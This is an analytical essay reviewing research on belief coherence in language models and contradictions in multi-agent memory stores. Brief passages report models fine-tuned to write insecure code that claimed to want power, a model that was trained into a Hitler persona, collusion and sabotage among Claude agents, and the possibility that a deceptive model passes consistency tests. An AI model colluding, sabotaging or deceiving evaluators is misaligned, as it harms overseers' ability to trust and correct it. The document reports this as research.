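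Further training can change this. Developers usually reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, being true becomes part of what the model's internal states are supposed to achieve, so those states can be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model trained this way ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they think is true, but point out that human perception raises a similar problem.

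They also define how strongly a model believes something (its credence). Suppose we ask a model whether the pump is in stock, and it gives a 60 per cent probability to replies that mean "yes", 20 per cent to replies that mean "no", and 20 per cent to replies that avoid the question. Its credence that the pump is in stock is the share of "yes" among the replies that answer the question, which is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. This definition wouldn't work for a model that lied about what it believed.

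Nothing in the definition guarantees that a model's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, but the philosopher James Joyce argued that they should. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the pump is in stock and 0.6 that it isn't. Its inaccuracy can be measured by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. The total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not the pump is in stock. Credences of 0.5 in both claims would total 0.50 either way. If the goal is accuracy, the model could therefore do better without any new information about the pump. Joyce proved that credences that break the rules of probability always have an alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are, while credences that obey the rules never do. Briggs and colleagues used the same idea to judge sets of yes-or-no answers.

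A model with both kinds of training may contradict itself because it fails to be rational or because it accurately imitates contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that in similar experiments, the incoherence of a model's probabilities tracked that of its training data.

Developers have some reason to expect better models to be more consistent, even where no norm applies. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models from five families that had only been pre-trained, and found that the larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more coherently when given new evidence. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since an arational system can still be coherent. But it means we can't use their distinction to tell which models we can predict by attributing beliefs,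 and that matters more for minimal rationality than whether a model deserves criticism.

### Coherence inside a model

Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to know the truth, it should work the same way across subjects, the model should use it to produce its output, and it should be coherent.

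Coherence here requires a model to accept what follows from the claims it treats as true, as well as to avoid contradictions. If its internal state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. If it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should do the same for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence in models as a matter of degree and don't require it to be perfect. Like Cherniak, they think people's beliefs are coherent enough to count as beliefs.

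This standard can be used to test probes, which are separate programs that read a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true. One earlier probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time about a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had detected something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

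Coherence alone can't identify a belief, because other properties are nearly as coherent as truth. For example, a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence instead of whether it is true, and still give very coherent answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone, partly because its behaviour is so limited and partly because we can't pay it for honest answers.

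### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) nevertheless looked for beliefs in behaviour. They took up the interpretationist idea that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts what it does, and asked whether a single number could predict many different answers about the same case.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

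For every case, the researchers asked for sixteen outputs in separate prompts. The table gives examples from the kidney domain.

| What the prompt asked for | Number of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | 1 | Estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. |
| One of five ranges or descriptions | 2 | Is the disease "somewhat likely"? |
| A plain decision | 1 | Should the patient have a screening test? |
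| A decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance is at least 10%. |
| A decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test. |
| A bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |

The examples in the last three rows call for the same decision. If the chance of disease is 10 per cent, the bet wins 9 points one time in ten and loses 1 point nine times in ten, so it breaks even. Anyone who wants only to maximise expected points should accept the bet when the chance is above 10 per cent and refuse it when the chance is below. The other prompts used equivalent thresholds of 5, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

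Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The probability the model reports is scattered around this number. Once we know the number, the model's answer to one prompt doesn't help us predict its answers to the others.

The equation for yes-or-no decisions uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The logarithm of the odds that the model decides "yes" equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the logarithm of the odds given by its hidden belief. Each prompt has its own constant and multiple, which are the same for every case. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the multiple determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point.

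Suppose that this point is 10 per cent for a prompt about screening. The following invented figures show how a small multiple differs from a large one.

| Hidden belief that the patient is ill | Chance of recommending a test, multiple of 1 | Chance of recommending a test, multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 98% |

The equations have to be this restrictive for the test to be informative. Without limits on how the hidden number relates to the answers, its decimal places could encode any sixteen answers, and the "belief" would explain as little as assigning a coin-tosser a new fragment for every minute of the day.

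The researchers fitted the equations separately for each model and domain, holding out a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred the hidden belief from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred the belief from the thirteen decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

One measure of the predictions was how often they put two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. For the most capable models, this score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. As a weaker model's hidden belief rose, it became more likely to say yes, but only gradually and erratically, whereas the most capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

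Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions. If the models had used one belief for placing bets and an unrelated one for giving advice, as a fragmented believer might, the second number should have helped more.

Smolin and Wilder also fitted the equations to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers for the third, then did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. Someone who has seen a strong model give medical advice can therefore predict something about how it will bet in a game of Werewolf, if they also know its beliefs about the player in question.

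For the best models, the single reported probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. In weaker models, it summarised the hidden belief less well.

Weaker models were also more sensitive to how a prompt presented a decision. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision with a stated threshold or stated costs. Smolin and Wilder illustrate this with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, in ascending order of capability. Of the three, Terra followed the stated thresholds most closely, and presentation had little effect on the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the effects irrational, since a risk-averse person might also be more reluctant to bet.

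The weaker models may be less consistent than their scores indicate. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a program could read all sixteen answers, which excluded 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases and none of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

Other researchers have tested whether a model's probability estimates obey the rules of probability, and models do much worse on these tests. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each subgroup. Suppose a model thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a patient is over sixty, a 50 per cent chance of disease if so, and a 10 per cent chance if not. Its overall estimate of disease should be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 per cent. If it reports 35 per cent, its estimates are inconsistent.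 On four medical tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the true frequencies, and none of the three was consistently the best.

Coherence also depends on whether the questions come in one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that across separate conversations, models often gave probabilities that broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Their earlier answers were in the context, so they may have adjusted later ones to match.

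Yamin and colleagues also tested whether reported probabilities explain decisions. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of disease for two groups of patients but diagnoses only the first group, and the disease later turns out to be more common there. The model's decisions must have used information that its reports left out. All 16 combinations of model and task showed some sign of this. (The researchers counted GPT-5 as two models because they ran it with both minimal and extensive reasoning.)

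Little information was usually missing. Knowing a model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions also tended to move in the right direction as the reported probabilities rose. They clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one, where Llama 4 Scout was judging children with fever.

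Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found a much larger gap between beliefs and actions in seven older models in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025). They asked the models how likely various future events were, then showed them market odds for the same events and asked them to bet. In every version of the test, each model bet against its own estimate at least 21 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so more than half the time. Seeing the market odds could have changed a model's estimate, but an estimate that moved only part of the way towards the market's would still favour the same side. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their results either.

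The bets were fairly consistent with one another. When the researchers changed the instructions about what to maximise, the directions of a model's bets still correlated at around 85 to 90 per cent with those of its earlier bets. So the models weren't betting at random, and their stated probabilities may not have reflected whatever guided their bets.

### Learning from new evidence

Bayes' theorem determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a model assigns a 20 per cent probability to a patient having diabetes, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then receives a high glucose reading, to which it assigns four times the probability in patients with diabetes as in those without. Its odds should become 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

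Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for a judgement, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared each model's new probability with the one Bayes' theorem gave from the model's own estimates. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. In every model except GPT-4o, the second judgement predicted the true diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra information. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first, whereas Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for reasoning before each answer.

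A language model can do better on a task when it departs from Bayes' theorem. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from the theorem. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong.

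For example, suppose a model in the warehouse starts with a 50 per cent credence that the pump is in stock, and a delivery note says that it is. If the model assumes that such notes are right 99 per cent of the time, updating by Bayes' theorem raises its credence to 99 per cent. But if the notes are right only 80 per cent of the time, the correct credence is 80 per cent, and a cautious model that moved halfway towards certainty, to 75 per cent, would be closer to it.

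In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, by contrast, probabilities calculated with Bayes' theorem usually predicted the diagnosis better than the ones the models gave. Whether more coherence would help a model therefore depends on how good its assumptions are. Cherniak thought a finite agent could sensibly leave some contradictions alone because removing them takes time. Chen and colleagues' result suggests another reason to tolerate inconsistency, since an agent with poor assumptions can do worse by following them strictly.

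### Breaking the rules in a predictable way

A model that breaks the rules of probability can still be easy to predict from one hidden belief if it breaks them in a regular way. For example, a model might exaggerate low probabilities by answering a question about any claim with 0.8 times its hidden degree of belief, plus 0.2.

| Hidden belief that the pump is in stock | Reported chance that it is in stock | Reported chance that it isn't | Total |
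|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 80% | 120% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| 75% | 80% | 40% | 120% |

The two reports always add up to 120 per cent, so the model breaks the rules every time. But anyone who knows how it exaggerates can work out its hidden belief exactly from either report. If the model ships the order whenever that belief is above 50 per cent, they can also predict every shipment. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models are similar, in that their answers to different prompts all depend on one degree of belief, though each kind of prompt may use a different scale. A model that calls an event 60 per cent likely and then refuses a favourable bet on it may still do both predictably.

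Conversely, a model could report probabilities that fit together perfectly and then make every decision by tossing a coin. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on the test of averages, so in practice, too, a model seems able to have one kind of coherence without the other.

A regular distortion doesn't explain everything that Pal and colleagues found. If a model's bets bore no relation to its stated probabilities, the observer couldn't convert one into the other by a change of scale, and would need one number to predict what the model says and another to predict how it bets. An interpretationist could still attribute beliefs to such a model, but would have to decide whether its bets or its words were better evidence of them.

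### Twenty answers to the same question

Models sometimes give conflicting answers because a question has several reasonable readings or because they have no preference, not because they are incoherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier experiments in which models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. The models' choices varied, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

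To avoid these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either serious or had clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times in separate conversations, and another model grouped the replies so that no single agent could sincerely hold replies from two different groups. The score is the effective number of positions per question, which is 1 if all 20 replies are compatible and 2 if they split evenly into two incompatible groups.

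The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. All 20 replies were compatible for 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Developers train their models to answer many questions of this kind in a particular way, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, so the result may not hold for questions outside that training.

The researchers also tested models further trained on a narrow task, which safety researchers use as stand-ins for dangerous AI. One had learned to write code with hidden security flaws. It averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it said in one conversation that it wanted power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place.

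Some of these models had also become worse at simple mathematics, so the training may have damaged them more generally. But others contradicted themselves more than ordinary models without getting worse at mathematics. Adding ordinary material to the training data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics.

### Beliefs that nobody has tested together

All of these experiments examine small groups of closely related answers. Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts concern one yes-or-no question about one case, and whether one patient has kidney disease doesn't logically depend on whether another does. Graham and colleagues compare replies to the same question. Their method could detect a contradiction like the one between entries 1 and 2 in the warehouse store, which list the pump as in stock and not in stock. It would miss the one among entries 1, 3 and 4, because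 those entries answer different questions.

The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model's beliefs are consistent as a whole, and they don't measure closure over long chains of inference. To measure closure, researchers would have to find a set of claims that a model accepts, work out what follows after ten or twenty steps, and check whether the model accepts that too. A model could pass all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's prompts on every case and still fail this test.

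A system with very little in the way of a mind could also pass their test. A calculator that works out a patient's risk of kidney disease from a few measurements and then applies whatever threshold the prompt states would pass, because one number would predict all its outputs perfectly. The strong models are more impressive because they did well in three unrelated domains without anyone writing rules for them. Still, Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and deny that the models have beliefs. Yamin and colleagues similarly concede that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their own tests.

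### Model, instance or persona

If a language model has beliefs, it isn't obvious which entity has them. Smolin and Wilder describe three candidates from recent philosophical work, including papers by David Chalmers and by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin. The first is the model itself, the fixed set of numbers that training produces. The second is an instance, the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain persona.

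Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances of the same model differ. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case without stating a probability. They then started five new instances from each piece of reasoning and asked each for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

Answers that followed the same reasoning tended to cluster. For example, the five answers that followed one piece of reasoning about a patient might lie near 25 per cent, and the five that followed another near 35 per cent. Shared reasoning explained about half the variation among the answers to a given case. The total variation may be small, so this doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from its reasoning in the moment. If all 25 answers lay between 29 and 31 per cent, the reasoning could explain half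 the variation and still hardly change the answer.

In a further test, the researchers inferred a belief from some of an instance's answers and used it to predict the rest. They also tried to predict those answers from another instance that had reasoned separately about the same case. This worked to some extent, but predictions from the instance's own answers were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin. So instances of one model share many beliefs but also form some of their own. The experiment didn't include the strongest models, which might differ less from one conversation to the next.

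An instance can also fail to maintain a belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The target tended to shift during the game. Unlike a person, who would remember the choice, a model that never writes it down may have nothing to keep it fixed. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when models answered a question repeatedly, their beliefs drifted at first and then settled into a coherent pattern.

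If personas were stable, it would be useful to attribute beliefs to them, because we could then predict how a model would behave in any conversation where it played the same character. Graham and colleagues give a reason not to assume they are. Other researchers had reported that a model took on Adolf Hitler's persona after they trained it on harmless facts that together matched his biography. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on the same material, it often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" The model seems to have learned to bring Hitler up rather than to play him consistently.

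Cherniak's question about split personalities applies to the model with five identities. We could treat each identity as a separate believer, but this would be useful only if knowing which identity was speaking helped us predict its other answers. Smolin and Wilder's method could test this by comparing predictions within one persona with predictions across several, though they applied it only to reasoning texts.

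The choice of believer also affects what counts as a contradiction. If a model gives 20 incompatible replies in 20 conversations, it contradicts itself when we treat the model as the believer, but when we treat each instance as a believer, the 20 instances disagree with each other. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest using both descriptions. We can predict how a model will usually judge patients of a certain kind by attributing beliefs to the model, but to predict what it will do next in a particular conversation, we also need to know what that instance has read and written. Two subagents that run on the same model can therefore agree about how reliable delivery notes are and still disagree about whether the pump is in stock.

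## Contradictions among the memories and subagents of language-model systems

Contradictions can enter a shared store even if every subagent reasons well. Outdated entries may stay beside new ones. Subagents may work from different evidence or omit a condition when summarizing their findings, and a lead agent may combine their answers without comparing them. Some of these faults make the collective contradict itself. Others leave its parts in disagreement, or leave its record consistent but missing something important.

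### Old facts that stay in the store

Suppose one subagent records in the morning that a pump is in stock, a customer collects it at noon, and another subagent records in the afternoon that it isn't in stock. Both entries are true if they carry times, but they contradict each other if the memory store drops the times. If the store then marks the morning entry as replaced, the system has adopted only the afternoon claim, but if it offers both entries as current to subagents that act on whatever they find, the system has adopted both.

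*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) warns of this risk in any memory that every agent can read and write. One remedy it describes is to let a single manager agent make all the changes, which is a strict form of authorised writing. But the manager still has to recognise when a new entry replaces an old one, and memory software doesn't always check for this. *StaleBench* (2026) tested two releases of one memory system by keeping only the oldest entry about each subject. This would do little harm if the system had already replaced its outdated facts, because the oldest remaining entry would also be the newest. The later release scored 0.007, about the same as a store that keeps everything, so it wasn't replacing old facts at all. The earlier release scored 0.353 or 0.140, depending on the version of the test.

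Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced a broader test called MemoryAgentBench. In one part, a system receives a long numbered list of facts, a piece at a time. The list includes many pairs made up of a true statement and a later, rewritten version that contradicts it. The instructions are to trust the statement with the higher number. The system answers questions that depend on a single fact, such as which country a tool comes from, or on a chain of facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

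On the longest list, of about 262,000 tokens, the best system answered 78 per cent of the single-fact questions and 28 per cent of the chained ones. Five specialised memory products answered 7 to 28 per cent of the single-fact questions, though they ran on a weaker model. When the list grew from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 100 to 61 per cent on single-fact questions and from 80 to 14 per cent on chained ones.

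Some of the errors recorded on chained questions come from the answer key. For *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program without a language model that keeps the newest statement about each fact and looks up the answers. It matched the key on 80.25 per cent of the test's 800 questions. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one had overwritten. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, but the official answer to a question that depends on India's capital is New Delhi, so a system that followed the instructions perfectly would be marked wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the key on 84.7 per cent of the questions that the program got right, but on only 10.4 per cent of the 67 with outdated answers.

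A warehouse could use the same kind of program if its subagents wrote entries in a few fixed forms and the newest entry was the right one. The second condition fails if a subagent copies yesterday's delivery note into the memory store after somebody has checked the shelf.

A subagent that receives the right entry can still answer wrongly if an outdated entry comes with it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four statements at a time from the MemoryAgentBench lists. In one condition, the models saw the newest statement that answered the question and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. With the outdated statement present, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65, and all 50 mistakes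 repeated the outdated fact. The instructions had told the models that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. However, the outdated facts were often true in the real world, so the models may have preferred them because they were familiar. For example, one outdated statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer one named Thomas Kyd.

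These tests score each answer separately and never check whether a system's answers contradict one another. A system that always gave the outdated fact would score badly while being consistent. Low scores are therefore better evidence of a failure to respond to new information than of inconsistency. If a store has marked an entry as replaced and one subagent still ships a pump based on that entry, the subagent has made a mistake about what the system accepts. But if subagents do this routinely, the system is acting on both the old entry and its replacement, however they are labeled.

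### Figures that never reach the lead

Subagents that read different documents may each form a reasonable view and never discover that their views conflict. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed such conflicts from the documents to the final report. In eleven tasks, agents had to review company documents and report anything worrying. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some folders but not others. Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with the same budget: one agent worked alone, a lead agent could choose whether to use workers, or the lead had to divide the documents among workers and couldn't read them itself.

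| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the agent in charge | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead may use workers | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead must use workers | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When delegation was compulsory, the system read more of the conflicting figures but flagged fewer of the conflicts in its reports. Between them, the workers read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker who sees one revenue figure has little reason to mention it, because it looks ordinary until someone compares it with the other.

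When one worker read both figures, the reports flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for one agent working alone on the same cases. When the figures went to different workers, the rate was 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the single agent. Even when both figures reached the lead, it flagged only 17.1 per cent of the conflicts if two workers had supplied one figure each, compared with 72.2 per cent if one worker had supplied both. Perhaps workers who had both figures often pointed out the conflict themselves. Who read what depended on the agents' own choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the evidence.

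The optional arrangement did best, though not simply because of teamwork. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna used workers in fewer than half their runs, and those workers hardly ever passed on both figures. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 used workers throughout, and it flagged 30.1 per cent of the conflicts, up from 15.8 per cent when it worked alone.

Until a figure gets into the report, the workers only have different information. If the lead prints one figure and never receives the other, the collective has adopted one claim, and its report is consistent. The collective contradicts itself if it prints both figures as fact. Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply that at least 27 of the 1,314 results were reports that contained both figures but didn't properly flag the conflict. Far more often, at least one figure never reached the report. Judging these systems by the contradictions in their reports would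 therefore make them seem much more coherent than the evidence they had collected.

Shortening reports can also create a contradiction that the evidence didn't contain. Suppose one worker reads that order 12 ships today if the payment clears, and reports that order 12 ships today. Another reads that the payment hasn't cleared, and reports that the order will stay in the warehouse. The reports conflict even though the documents are consistent. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which condensing an agent's context silently removed constraints on its task, and other research in which facts passed between agents lost the privacy rules that governed their use. If the lead puts the first worker's report in the shared store and dispatch acts on it, the system has adopted the claim without its condition. The system contradicts itself only if it also adopts the second report. Otherwise it has a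 false belief that one of its workers could have prevented.

### Merging answers and choosing between them

A lead agent that pastes two conflicting answers into one document and issues it in the system's name has adopted both. Voting prevents this for one question at a time, but as *LatticeMind* (2026) points out, methods that choose between answers don't keep a lasting record of which items the system still trusts and which it has replaced. In its example, two agents disagree about a fact. One reads the official policy and writes that approvals should follow a new path, while the other relies on an old note and writes that the old path is still active. A third agent proposes a Tuesday rollout that overlaps one the team has already accepted. If the team accepts both plans and can't carry them out together, its intentions conflict, even though no agent has said anything false about the rollouts.

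When two claims conflict, many shared stores keep only the most recently written one, which may mean losing the correct one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) proposes scoring each claim instead. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how recent the claim is, how good its evidence is, and how reliable its author has been on that subject. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the store keeps both claims.

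Suppose that in the warehouse the store can verify both the delivery note behind entry 1 and a sensor reading of the empty shelf, and that neither author has a track record. The scheme rates a document at 0.75, a sensor reading at 0.85 and an unknown author at 0.5. Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours.

| | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery note, one day old | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
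| Delivery note, new | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Shelf reading, new | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The shelf reading replaces the day-old note because the gap is 0.20. If the note is also new, the gap is only 0.03, so the store keeps the claim it already had as the active one and records the other as a pending alternative. The system has then adopted one claim while recording that it is disputed. This is close to quarantine, except that subagents may still act on the active claim during the dispute.

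On a test with invented people and facts, letting the latest write win replaced a correct claim with a wrong one in 23.3 per cent of the cases it decided. Using the scores instead reduced this to 12.7 per cent. On a question-answering test, the rate fell from 12.2 to 3.9 per cent. But the scores settled only 57.7 per cent of cases on the first test and 20.6 per cent on the second, whereas the old method had settled most of them.

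The scheme compares claims only when subagents write them to the same place in the store. It could catch a conflict between entries 1 and 2, which are both about whether the pump is in stock. Entries 1, 3 and 4 would probably be stored in three different places, so the scheme wouldn't compare them.

The order of writes can also matter. When Jlassi and colleagues replayed a series of writes one after another, the store always ended in the same state. When agents submitted the same writes all at once, the results matched in 30 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and never on two others. No claims were missing, but different ones were active. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that chip designers have exact rules for when one processor's writes become visible to others, and that agent memory has no equivalent. Such rules govern what engineers call "memory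 consistency", which differs from consistency among claims. Every subagent could see the same writes in the same order and still find the pump listed as both in stock and out of stock.

Many failures in these systems involve no contradiction of either kind. A subagent may repeat work that another has finished, ignore an instruction, or stop before the job is done. If a wrong stock figure overwrites the right one, the memory store is still consistent but no longer accurate. In Pettit's terms, these are failures to respond to evidence or to act on one's attitudes, and a collective can lose its claim to agency because of them even if no two of its entries conflict.

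### A store with a proof checker

The agents that first proved Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form used a much stricter store. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. The agents lost track of the work in their first attempts, but succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. They used it to decide what to prove next and to find results to reuse.

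Any agent could suggest a statement, but it became a theorem only if Lean accepted a proof. Lean lets people mark gaps in a proof with placeholders, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains none. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. This check matters because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

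If Lean's logic is consistent and its checker works correctly, one agent can't prove a claim while another proves its denial. The guarantee covers contradictions among any number of claims, so it would also rule out a set like entries 1, 3 and 4. It doesn't require the agents to be careful or to have different opinions, or anyone to read all 13 million lines. Unlike a supermajority rule, which can guarantee full consistency only if each voter is consistent, a proof checker can guarantee it even when the agents often contradict themselves.

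However, the checker doesn't cover everything the team relied on. Prove2Me kept a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could search for it, and Lean can't check whether the description is accurate. Two agents might define the same mathematical object differently and build theories that don't fit together, and Lean would accept both. Unproved statements can also contradict each other. If one agent plans to prove a lemma and another its negation, the checker will eventually stop at least one of them, but only after someone has wasted effort.

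A program that inspects finished proofs also doesn't set priorities. Peng sometimes set them, for instance by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, about 800 of which the final proof didn't need. Anthropic's experiments with other groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, which the program isn't designed to detect.

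The proof-writing team therefore had consistent beliefs, at least about mathematics, even when its plans conflicted. A warehouse can also require an outside check before others rely on an entry, using a shelf count instead of a proof. But unlike a proof, a shelf count may be out of date within the hour, so the warehouse would have to keep checking whether the pump is there.

### Three warehouses in different states of disorder

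The rival accounts of minimal rationality can agree about a consistent system but disagree about inconsistent ones. Suppose three warehouses have similar subagents that treat whatever is in the memory store as settled.

- **Door warehouse.** One entry lists the loading bay door as green and another as not green. Nobody ever uses either entry.
- **Pump warehouse.** The store has the six original entries. Dispatch relies on entries 1 and 3 and ships pumps, while the subagent that answers customers relies on entry 4 and apologises for delays. Orders for anything else go smoothly.
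- **Payment warehouse.** One entry requires every order to ship on the day it arrives, and another forbids shipping until the payment clears, which always takes two days. Dispatch follows whichever entry it reads first, and the order varies unpredictably.

| Standard | Door warehouse | Pump warehouse | Payment warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consistency | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2-consistency | Fails | Fails | Fails |
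| Cherniak's minimal conditions | Passes | Passes, if it corrects some contradictions | Fails on when to ship |
| Hoek's conditions | Passes, if the door entries aren't beliefs | Fails on whether the pump is in stock | Fails on when to ship |
| Fragmentation | Passes | Passes | Depends on what dispatch reads |
| Interpretationism | Passes | Passes | Fails on when to ship |
| Pettit's test of self-correction | Depends on its response to criticism | Depends on its response to criticism | Depends on its response to criticism |

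If we applied full consistency or 2-consistency to everything in each store, we would get the same result for all three warehouses, because each store contains two entries that conflict directly.

The door warehouse poses little difficulty for most of the other accounts. No subagent relies on the entries about the door, so the contradiction exists only in the files, like the one about the founding date in the company's archive. For the same reason, the contradiction doesn't count against the warehouse on Hoek's account, under which the warehouse would otherwise have two answers to whether the door is green. It would count if a painter called and two subagents gave different answers.

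The accounts begin to disagree over the pump warehouse. Cherniak would allow a few contradictions between different subagents' contexts. A fragmentation theorist can describe the warehouse with one row for dispatch and another for customer service, and an interpretationist can use those rows to predict both that dispatch will send the parcel and that customer service will apologize. Hoek's conditions forbid a believer to give two answers to one question, however few decisions it affects. But none of these accounts has to say that the warehouse simply believes the pump is in stock. They disagree only over whether its inconsistency about pumps counts against the system as a whole. Hoek's remark that people meet his conditions "for the most part" suggests that it need not, as long as the warehouse answers most other questions consistently.

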